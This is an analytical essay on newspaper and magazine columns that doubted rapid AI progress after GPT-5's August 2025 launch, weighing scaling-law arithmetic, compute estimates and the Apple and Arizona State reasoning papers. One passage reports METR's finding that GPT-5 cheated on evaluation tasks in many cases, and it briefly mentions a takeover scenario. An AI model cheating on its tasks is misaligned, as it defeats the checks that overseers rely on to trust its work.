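# Newspaper and magazine columns that doubted rapid AI progress after GPT-5, and what they did to concern about catastrophe

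## The GPT-5 launch and the columns that followed

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Many users and reviewers found GPT-5 disappointing. Over the next few months, newspaper and magazine writers drew broader conclusions from that disappointment, arguing that AI progress had stalled, that talk of machines far cleverer than people was overblown, or that investment in the industry was a bubble. Some also said this made fears of an AI catastrophe look premature.

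### The terms of the dispute

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learns to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, it learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A reasoning model is an LLM that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and so uses more computing time on hard questions. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024.

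Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but writers set different standards for it. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system able to do a human's job, according to the Guardian's *‘It’s missing something’* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models* uses a stricter test, human level or better in all cognitive tasks. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) requires AI to be "as smart and as flexible as any human expert". A system could pass the first test and fail the other two. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

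A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or another dangerous level of AI ability will arrive. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Two texts from spring 2025 show the range of opinion. In "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI automates AI research in early 2026 and humanity loses control of its future by the end of 2027. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a powerful tool that will spread slowly, as electricity did, and stay under human control.

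### How columns sounded after GPT-4

The press had greeted GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4, with something close to alarm. Days after its release in March 2023, hundreds of experts called for a pause of at least six months in developing anything more powerful. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) measured the mood of that time by a 2023 survey by the researcher Katja Grace. It found that between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. Later in 2023 *The New Yorker* ran Joshua Rothman's profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, titled "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built". Rothman told Nieman Storyboard that he chose Hinton partly because Hinton had begun warning about AI. The tone lasted well into 2025. That March the *New York Times* ran a column by Ezra Klein titled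 "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", which is cited in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. Five months later Newport's article on stalled progress appeared in the *New Yorker* column that Rothman normally writes.

*AI plateau?* (2025), in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, drew the bluntest contrast between the 2023 pause letter and GPT-5. It called the scientists' fears "misplaced" because the new model was "simply not that impressive". A single product launch is weak evidence for that conclusion, and this launch was also muddled.

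### What happened in August

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations very high. Before the release he told an interviewer that GPT-5 had answered a question he could not answer himself, which left him feeling briefly useless, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. In the same interview he compared AI developers to the Manhattan Project scientists watching their first test, though he was speaking of AI in general. At the press briefing he said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", as BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported. He also called it "very A.G.I.-like", a phrase Ian Krietzberg quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* for the news site Puck. But Altman told reporters plainly that GPT-5 was not AGI, partly because it could not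 keep learning after its release. Marcus's later complaint that OpenAI had more or less sold the model as AGI is therefore somewhat unfair, though understandable.

Reporters had settled on the release as a test. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) framed the launch as a measure of whether AI was advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau. GPT-5 had arrived much later than OpenAI first promised, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) observed that the industry's leaders had kept raising the stakes in the meantime.

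Much of the trouble on launch day came from a broken router. GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast, efficient model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router, software that chooses between them by judging how complex the question is and whether the user has asked for careful thought. Altman admitted the next day, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his weblog, that the router had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

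GPT-5's quality remained uneven after the router was fixed. In another post that Willison recorded, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that GPT-5 topped the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings at its highest effort setting but ranked below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its lowest. Mollick wrote that unless users paid and knew which setting to pick, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation.

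OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and several other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Willison noted that there was no notice period and that old conversations reopened in the new model. Some people lost a working routine, and others lost what they regarded as a companion. Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that a Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for GPT-4o's return. Within a day, on 8 August, Altman promised to bring it back for paying "Plus" subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told reporters at a dinner the following week, as Roytburg (2025) relayed from The Verge in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

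Calcalist read the return of GPT-4o as an indirect admission that the new model was barely an improvement. That reading is too quick. Many of the complaints were about GPT-4o's warmth, and people can miss a chatty model without its being the more capable one. (Some users did say that GPT-5 wrote worse, which is a complaint about ability.)

GPT-5's mistakes also spread quickly. When asked how many times the letter "b" appears in "blueberry", it answered three. When shown a photograph of a zebra with five legs, it attributed the extra leg to an optical illusion. OpenAI's own livestream included charts whose bars did not match their numbers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that Altman blamed tired staff and said the charts in the accompanying blog post were correct. The mockery was fair, but these errors are weak evidence about the limits of the technology, because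 a screenshot seldom shows which of the models behind the router produced the answer.

The test results got less attention. OpenAI reported 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With its reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave answers containing a factual error about 80% less often than o3, the company's previous reasoning model. These are a seller's figures, and GPT-5 did not win everywhere: Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept a clear lead on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test that people find easy and AI finds hard. But outside testers saw progress too. METR, a research organisation that measures what models can do and how dangerous they might be, found that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person two hours and seventeen minutes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no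 slowdown*, a newsletter published the day after the launch, called this a record for a language model. (The length of task that a model completes half the time is its time horizon.)

Hardly any of the disappointed pieces covered the safety side of the release in any depth. OpenAI chose to treat the reasoning model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached that level and was acting as a precaution. METR examined the model before release for the risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that its monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating on tasks in many cases, but that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Some writers took the release as a reason to relax, but OpenAI and METR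 handled it with more caution than earlier releases.

### Who was writing, and in what capacity

The pieces often grouped together as "the columns" after GPT-5 include staff columns, guest essays, news analysis and newsletters. A staff columnist, such as Klein at *The New York Times* or John Thornhill at the *Financial Times*, is paid to give opinions on many subjects and has a reputation at the paper to protect. A guest essay comes from an outsider, usually someone with expertise and often with a stake in the subject. Marcus's *Times* piece was a guest essay, as the blogger Dennis Simanaitis (2025) noted when he summarised it, and its byline disclosed that Marcus had founded two AI companies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote another with a co-author. News analysis is written by a reporter and relies on the people the reporter interviews. A newsletter may have no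 editor.

Some of these pieces are hard to categorize. Newport is a professor who was standing in for a staff columnist. David Wallace-Wells writes opinion for the *Times*, but his piece went out as a subscriber newsletter.

The pieces also drew on some of the same people, so a reader who saw the stall claim in five places that month may have seen only two people's opinions. Marcus published his first verdict, *GPT-5 hot take*, in his newsletter on launch day, granting "good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap. He then gave quotes to Newport and was the subject of a *Fortune* article, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025), before writing for the *Times* himself. Calcalist also quoted him. On 23 August NSPR (2025), a Californian public radio station, carried an interview that presented Newport's argument.

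Not everyone joined in. Klein wrote the best-known dissent, *How ChatGPT Surprised Me* (2025), in The New York Times, and the Oman Observer also ran it as *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025). The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought the model was a routine step and the product was useful. Max Read, in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, expected AI to turn out ordinary in the way that Facebook is ordinary, and meant this as a criticism. The doubts continued into the winter, and *Are you feeling it?*, an essay from late 2025, likened belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. By December, however, Schmidt (2025) was again writing about AGI in grand terms in *How the U.S. Can Lead*.

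| Date (2025) | Author or title | Outlet | Kind | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Marcus | Own site | Newsletter | Good progress, no giant leap |
| 7 August | Krietzberg | Puck | News analysis | An upgrade, short of a breakthrough |
| 8 August | Transformer | Own site | Newsletter | A modest model, but no slowdown |
| 10 August | Evans | Own site | Newsletter | Steady progress, better product |
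| 12 August | Newport | The New Yorker | Column, by a stand-in | LLM progress has stalled |
| August | Read | Own site | Newsletter | AI is "normal" in a bad way |
| 19 August | Schmidt and a co-author | The New York Times | Guest essay | Stop fixating on AGI, use the tools |
| 20 August | Wallace-Wells | The New York Times | Staff writer's newsletter | "Normal" AI is the new consensus |
| By 24 August | Thornhill | Financial Times | Staff column | A crash, then a golden age |
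| 24 August | Klein | The New York Times | Staff column | GPT-5 feels like a leap to use |
| 24 August | Lichtenberg | Fortune | News analysis | The backlash bears Marcus out |
| 3 September | Marcus | The New York Times | Guest essay | Scaling has lost steam |
| Late 2025 | *Are you feeling it?* | MIT Technology Review | Magazine essay | AGI belief resembles a conspiracy theory |
| 29 December | Schmidt | TIME | Guest essay | The stakes of AGI are "immense" |

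### Three claims that come apart

Most of the sceptical pieces make one or more of three claims. The first is that models have stopped improving much. The second is that superintelligence is far off, or a fantasy, or a distraction from the tools people already have. The third is that investors have paid more for AI than it will ever earn back. The claims are compatible, and Newport's article touches on all of them, but none implies the others.

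Altman is the clearest example of someone who held only the third view. At the August dinner he agreed that investors were overexcited about AI, but also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He said OpenAI already had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Thornhill likewise told readers to expect a crash and then a golden age, as with earlier technologies that ruined their investors but left something valuable behind.

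Klein believed that AI capabilities would keep advancing, but he was "quite sceptical" of stories in which a superintelligence takes power without making any obvious mistakes on the way. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is similar, since in their account law firms, hospitals and other institutions have to reorganise before a better model changes much.

Marcus combined the first and third claims but held only a mild form of the second. He thought LLMs had run into their limits and the market made no sense, yet he told Newport that AGI could arrive as early as the 2030s by other techniques. Newport posted a version of his argument on his own site as *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and one commenter made a related objection to the title, saying that LLMs might not get much better, but AI is a much broader category and LLMs have existed only since 2018. Another commenter accepted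 the stall but doubted that it mattered commercially, because people had barely begun to find uses for the models they had. Holding the first claim without the third in this way is coherent, because a technology can stop improving and still repay its investors if enough customers want it as it is.

The separation matters for testing the columns against events. A market crash would not show that the models had stalled, and investors could still lose money despite rapid progress if competition drove prices down to cost.

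## The claim that making models bigger had stopped working

Columnists who claimed that AI had stalled usually said the reason was that scaling, the method behind the earlier leaps, no longer worked. Newport gave the fullest history of that idea in his *New Yorker* column of 12 August 2025. Marcus stated the conclusion most confidently in his *New York Times* guest essay of 3 September. Their combined argument has five steps.

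1. The big gains up to GPT-4 came from scaling.
2. GPT-5 was the test of whether scaling still worked.
3. GPT-5 disappointed.
4. Post-training, which AI companies took up instead, improves models only in narrow areas.
5. So AGI is not near, at least by this route.

Marcus and Newport rely on different evidence. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He also wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and that most people regarded Meta's much larger Llama 4 as a failure. He says almost nothing about post-training. Newport dates the failure to 2024, when OpenAI was working on a model code-named Orion. The news site The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In Newport's account, the companies then turned from pre-training to post-training, and GPT-5 mostly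 packaged together models that OpenAI had already refined through post-training.

Marcus treats GPT-5 as evidence about scaling, while Newport treats it as evidence about post-training. One model is unlikely to be strong evidence about both. If GPT-5 was mainly a product of post-training, its reception is a poor guide to how a much bigger model would have performed.

### The arithmetic of the scaling law

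Newport starts his history in January 2020 with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Many experts then expected that language models above a certain size would just memorise their training text. The OpenAI team trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or computing power ("compute"), as long as the other two did not hold the model back. For compute, the formula is

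L = (k / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training and k is a constant. The exponent, 0.050, is very small. With ten times the compute, the loss drops to 10^−0.05, or 0.891, of what it was, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute (the 20 is 1 divided by 0.05), which is slightly more than a million.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Cut in loss |
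|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

Under the power law, each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Newport instead describes the power law as "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick", which suggests returns that shoot upwards. A hockey stick does appear if one plots the compute needed for each level of accuracy, but its steep part shows the compute requirement rising.

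The philosopher Toby Ord drew that graph in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), seven months before GPT-5. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the power is much above three. Ord's paradox is that AI scaling looks very impressive over time but very unimpressive per unit of resources. GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and people would usually expect 70 times the resources to make a noticeable difference. Newport calls GPT-3 "ten times larger" than GPT-2, which makes the leap seem to have needed much less compute than it did. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the industry had already used a million times the compute to halve the error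 once. A second halving would need another factor of a million, and a third was "probably" out of reach.

Ord argues that AI companies scaled anyway because they had a lot of room to spend more. Training runs in 2020 were cheap by the standards of a large company, which could afford thousands of times more, and a system able to do much of the world's work would repay almost any investment. Revenue might also rise much faster than accuracy, because a slightly more reliable model may attract many more customers.

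Percentage changes in loss are easy to misread because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. A model with a loss of 6 gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 1 in 400, and one with a loss of 3 gives it about 1 in 20. "Halving the loss" here therefore makes that probability about twenty times higher. That is still a poor gain for a millionfold increase in compute, but less absurd than it first sounds. Loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". A model may go from useless to useful at some task while its loss falls by a few percent.

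In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues also predicted that their own formulas would fail. Loss cannot fall to zero, because some of language is unpredictable. Two of the formulas also contradicted each other at large scale, because the most efficient way of using compute added training data too slowly. They estimated that the trends would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4, usually cited as the triumph of scaling, used more than twenty times that amount on Ord's figures, so it was already beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues trusted their law. By then developers had changed the mix of data and parameters.

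Marcus is right that scaling laws are "hypotheses based on historical trends", unlike the law of gravity. This is now the ordinary technical view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings. But a trend with steep diminishing returns will disappoint people long before it stops holding. Newport and Marcus mostly offered evidence that new models had fallen short of hopes. To show that scaling had "stopped working", they would have needed a case in which loss, or some other consistent measure of ability, was worse than the curve predicted.

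Their first premise, that past gains came from scaling, is largely true. Ord cites an estimate that compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. By that estimate, algorithms supplied around 40% of the growth in what he calls effective compute, a contribution Newport's history leaves out.

### Whether GPT-5 was a test of scaling

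GPT-5 was probably not a scaled-up model. Until then, OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. GPT-5 likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI's figures are estimates because OpenAI had not published them.

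Epoch's explanation is about cost. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September of that year, they learned how to scale up the post-training that produces reasoning models, and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch cautions that the tenfold saving is rough and varies with the test. The saving also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

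OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for experiments, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that OpenAI's supply of chips was a limit. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 10^27 operations, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that this would occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The two accounts agree, but they are not independent, since Transformer drew heavily on Epoch's work.

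Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, complained that Marcus's essay never mentioned any of this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recorded the argument that followed in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. Marcus called the objection intellectually dishonest. He said GPT-5 was at least as big as GPT-4.5 and "surely scaled up" from GPT-4, which was the comparison he had made. Hashim replied that GPT-5 was certainly not ten times bigger than GPT-4, and that plenty of evidence suggested it was smaller than GPT-4.5. Marcus then conceded that GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 might be the same size, but argued that if OpenAI had not scaled up, despite everything its publicity implied, that was "even more reason" to think it knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. Another participant answered that the two models could hardly be the same size, since OpenAI had struggled to serve GPT-4.5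 and charged developers far more for it.

Hashim was right on the narrow point. A *Times* reader would have come away thinking that OpenAI had built a gigantic model and got little for it. Marcus's fallback argument is better than his essay, because a company founded on scaling reveals something when it declines to scale. Zvi concedes that raw size had "lost steam" relative to other methods, though he thinks o1 and o3 had already made that obvious. But a company may stop making its models bigger because it has found a cheaper way to improve them, even if making them bigger still works as well as before.

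GPT-4.5 would have been much better evidence for the claim. It was the finished version of Orion, a large model, and it impressed few people. You believes OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded that as a disaster. But the increase in compute was also smaller than before. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By the 2020 formula, the first increase should cut loss by 21% and the second by 11%. The Information described Orion's increase in quality as "far smaller" than the previous one, which is roughly what one would expect if the law still held. One would also expect it if the law had started to fail, so Orion alone cannot show which is true.

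Grok 4 is Marcus's strongest example, since a hundredfold increase at one company is a genuine scale-up. But in Newport's account, xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 top-end chips, failed to get well ahead of its competitors, and only then turned to post-training to make Grok 4. Some observers blamed xAI's methods. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that the company had "tried to brute force their way to a result" without the refinements its rivals had made. That explanation is plausible but convenient, since defenders of scaling could give it for almost any large model that flopped.

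According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Under the 2020 formula, tripling compute cuts loss by 5%. Newport was therefore right that the industry had largely stopped getting its gains from bigger pre-training runs. But Epoch's comparison of test scores finds dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it does from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so most of the recent improvement must have come from something else. Post-training is the obvious candidate, and Newport's case depends on it being a weak source of gains.

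### Apple's puzzles

Newport cited two papers to argue that reasoning models were weaker than their test scores suggested, and Marcus emphasized both in his newsletter. In the first, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) worried that models might have seen the answers to popular mathematics tests during training, so they instead used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time.

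The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They took 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. They also scored OpenAI's o3-mini on final answers.

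On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium puzzles the reasoning models won clearly. On hard ones both failed almost completely. Newport reported the collapse and left out the middle result, which matters because it is a benefit of the very post-training he was calling narrow. (He quotes the paper as saying that performance collapsed "to zero"; it also circulates with the wording "near-zero".)

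Two findings are harder to dismiss. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models collapsed, the models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same difficulty.

In a rebuttal published within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the experiment's design. Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Some models cut long Hanoi solutions short, saying they were doing so to save space. When Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly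 always got it right.

Lawsen is right that some of the puzzles were impossible, which is embarrassing for the Apple team. The rest of his argument is weaker. By his own corrected figures, the models had room to write out the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 12 or 13 disks, but most collapsed before 9. He admits that he ran too few trials for proper statistics, and that Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. Recalling a textbook program is also different from carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. The two sides also explain the Apple team's oddest result differently. Claude could produce around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle that has an 11-move solution. Lawsen argues that each Hanoi move takes almost no working out, so a long solution need not be hard. Shojaee and colleagues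 suspected instead that large River Crossing examples are rare on the web, which would fit Marcus's view that models do best on problems close to what they have already seen.

Some of the "collapse" may just be small errors adding up. Suppose a model writes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, as Lawsen estimates, and gets one token in a thousand wrong. Its chance of a perfect solution is then 73% with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and less than one in twenty thousand with 10, even though its reliability at each step stays the same. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks by hand would probably slip somewhere too. Small errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but they do make the sharp drop in scores a poor measure of whether a model can reason.

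### The letters experiment from Arizona State

The second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the week of GPT-5's launch. It concluded that step-by-step reasoning in language models is "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the range of the training data. Newport and Marcus both quoted the phrase.

The Arizona State University team trained its own models from scratch on strings of four letters. The models learned two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the last letter to the front, turning APPLE into EAPPL. Each problem required two operations in a row, with the intermediate step written out. A model tested on the combination it had trained on scored 100%. A model trained on every combination except the alphabet shift done twice got 0.01% of the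 double-shift problems right, although it had often used the shift with the other operation. Models trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of three or five letters. Practice on the new kind of problem equal to about 0.015% of the data was enough for the models to learn it quickly.

The experiment is clean and convincing within its limits, but those limits are severe. The standard model had 4 layers and, by the software engineer Goedecke's count, about 600,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest model in the 2020 scaling paper. It was trained only on letter strings. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the work with other model sizes and got similar results. They say their principles extend to large commercial models, but they did not run the experiment on any. Their only evidence about those models is one answer from Google's Gemini, which called 1776 a leap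 year in its reasoning and then a normal year in its conclusion.

Marcus went well beyond this. In his newsletter post *GPT-5* (2025), written two days after the launch, he said the Arizona team had shown the failure to generalise "even in the latest, greatest models". In fact, the team had shown it in very small models. That makes the experiment a poor argument for his broader idea, which he has held since 1998, that neural networks handle new cases well only when these resemble their training examples. The mistakes big models make with chess rules and altered riddles do fit that idea. But the letters experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on most of the internet still meets enough unfamiliar problems for the weakness to matter.

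### How narrow the gains from post-training were

Newport granted that GPT-5 wrote better code and more natural prose, but he likened the changes to a software update and concluded that "no amount of tweaking" would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He also quoted Marcus, who was not hearing many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. That is weak evidence, because companies adopt new tools slowly and Marcus hears from a particular set of people. In the comments under Newport's own summary of the article, one specialist reported that GPT-5's reasoning mode had invented references, including one to the person who had posed the question, while another reader credited reasoning models with large gains at work.

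Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Zvi's reply to Marcus, made a stronger case than either columnist that AI progress was narrow. He noted that AI companies now pay large numbers of doctors, scientists and other experts to write out problems and worked answers, and build replicas of popular websites for models to practise on. He compared this to older expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and typing in their rules one by one. If models improve only where somebody has paid for examples, rising scores in mathematics or coding are not evidence of growing general ability.

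The comparison has some merit, but results from summer 2025 had already cast doubt on it. That July, an unreleased general reasoning model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same model then did so at the equivalent programming contest. Olympiad problems are new each year, so the model could not have succeeded by training on the answers. Practice on similar problems surely helped, as it helps human contestants. Still, a bespoke tweak does not easily explain how one model did so well at two contests that require different skills.

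Newport's last step, from narrow gains to distant AGI, also assumes that no third method will turn up. Reasoning models were a new method when pre-training slowed in 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, hailed them that autumn as "a new scaling law", while Marcus, in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, took the same remark as a concession that the old one had failed. Both descriptions are fair. Ethan Mollick observed, in a post that Zvi quotes, that computer chips improved exponentially for 60 years through a succession of techniques, each taking over as an older one reached its limits. AI research may not keep producing replacements, but a forecast that treats the current method as the last one makes a strong claim about future research, and neither column defends it.

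### Bigger runs, and Marcus's alternative

Epoch AI expected the pause in pre-training to be short. Companies were expanding reasoning training perhaps tenfold every four months, so it would soon cost as much as everything else put together. In September 2025 Epoch doubted that this growth could last much more than another year. It argued that further progress would then require larger total budgets again, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 operations before 2027, because the data centres would take time to build. xAI might already have done one, but other estimates put its largest run nearer to a tenth of that size.

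OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026, and AI became much more capable over the year, which is strong evidence against a general stall. The dispute about scaling remains open, because a model may improve through a bigger pre-training run, more post-training or a more efficient recipe, and its scores don't show how much each contributed. Marcus thought GPT-5 had completed the test of a further hundredfold step in pre-training beyond GPT-4. If You's date is right, that test had barely begun by the end of 2026.

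Doubts about reasoning models also continued, but their focus shifted. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a growing body of research that questions whether the steps a model writes down reflect how it reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, also of Arizona State, calls those steps "mumblings". This complaint differs from Newport's, because a model whose written reasoning is a poor record of its workings may still get the right answer, including on problems it has never seen.

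Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI as an alternative to scaling. It joins neural networks to explicit logic and rules like those in ordinary computer programs. He wanted researchers to give systems an explicit model of the world, build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, and stop relying on one mechanism for everything. He wrote that this approach "may well eclipse pure scaling" by the end of the decade.

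Whether that forecast is coming true depends on how strictly it is read. In a loose sense, combining neural networks with symbolic logic already works. When Lawsen asked models for a program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote a few lines of code that would print all 32,767 moves correctly when run. Marcus can fairly say that the models did better once they handed the exact work to a symbolic tool, and his essay names Amazon and Google DeepMind as companies taking a hybrid approach. But these were the same scaled-up language models he wanted the field to move beyond, and they had learned to program from text, with no built-in concepts. The stricter version, in which designers supply the knowledge and the logic, has not displaced them. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine still described reasoning models as essentially just language models that feed their own text back to themselves.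 Marcus's deadline is some years off. But "pure scaling" was already a poor description of what the leading companies were doing when he wrote, so the forecast could come true as worded without lending much support to the research programme behind it.

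## The claim that GPT-5 was only a small advance

Most of the August 2025 columnists thought GPT-5 was only a small advance, and several concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing. They used "slowing" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "slowing"

The claim most often meant that new releases surprised people less, and GPT-5 clearly did surprise people less than GPT-4 had. But surprise is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing, because it depends on what people expected and how recently they had last seen a new model.

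"Slowing" can also mean that scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, rise by less each year. It can mean that the people who use the models don't get much more done, which can be true in most offices even while scores climb steeply. Or it can mean that each improvement takes more money and computing power than the one before, which the scaling law predicts even when everything is going well.

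Few writers had evidence about benchmark trends, but Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, an essay that The Conversation published on 11 August, gave a single score. GPT-5 got 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on scientific and other subjects, slightly below the 44% reported for Grok 4. Failing to beat a month-old rival is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't show a slowdown, because the leading models had scored below 10% when the test came out that January.

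| Piece | Evidence it offered | Kind of slowing the evidence bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Calcalist | The model did not impress, and GPT-4o came back | Less surprise |
| The Conversation | 42% on one test, against a rival's 44% | Less surprise |
| New Scientist | Smaller rises on two older tests | Flatter benchmarks |
| Newport | Few companies told Marcus that 2025 models were much more useful | Less added usefulness |
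| Newport | Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 | More cost per gain |
| Marcus | Grok 4 had 100 times Grok 2's training and was moderately better | More cost per gain |

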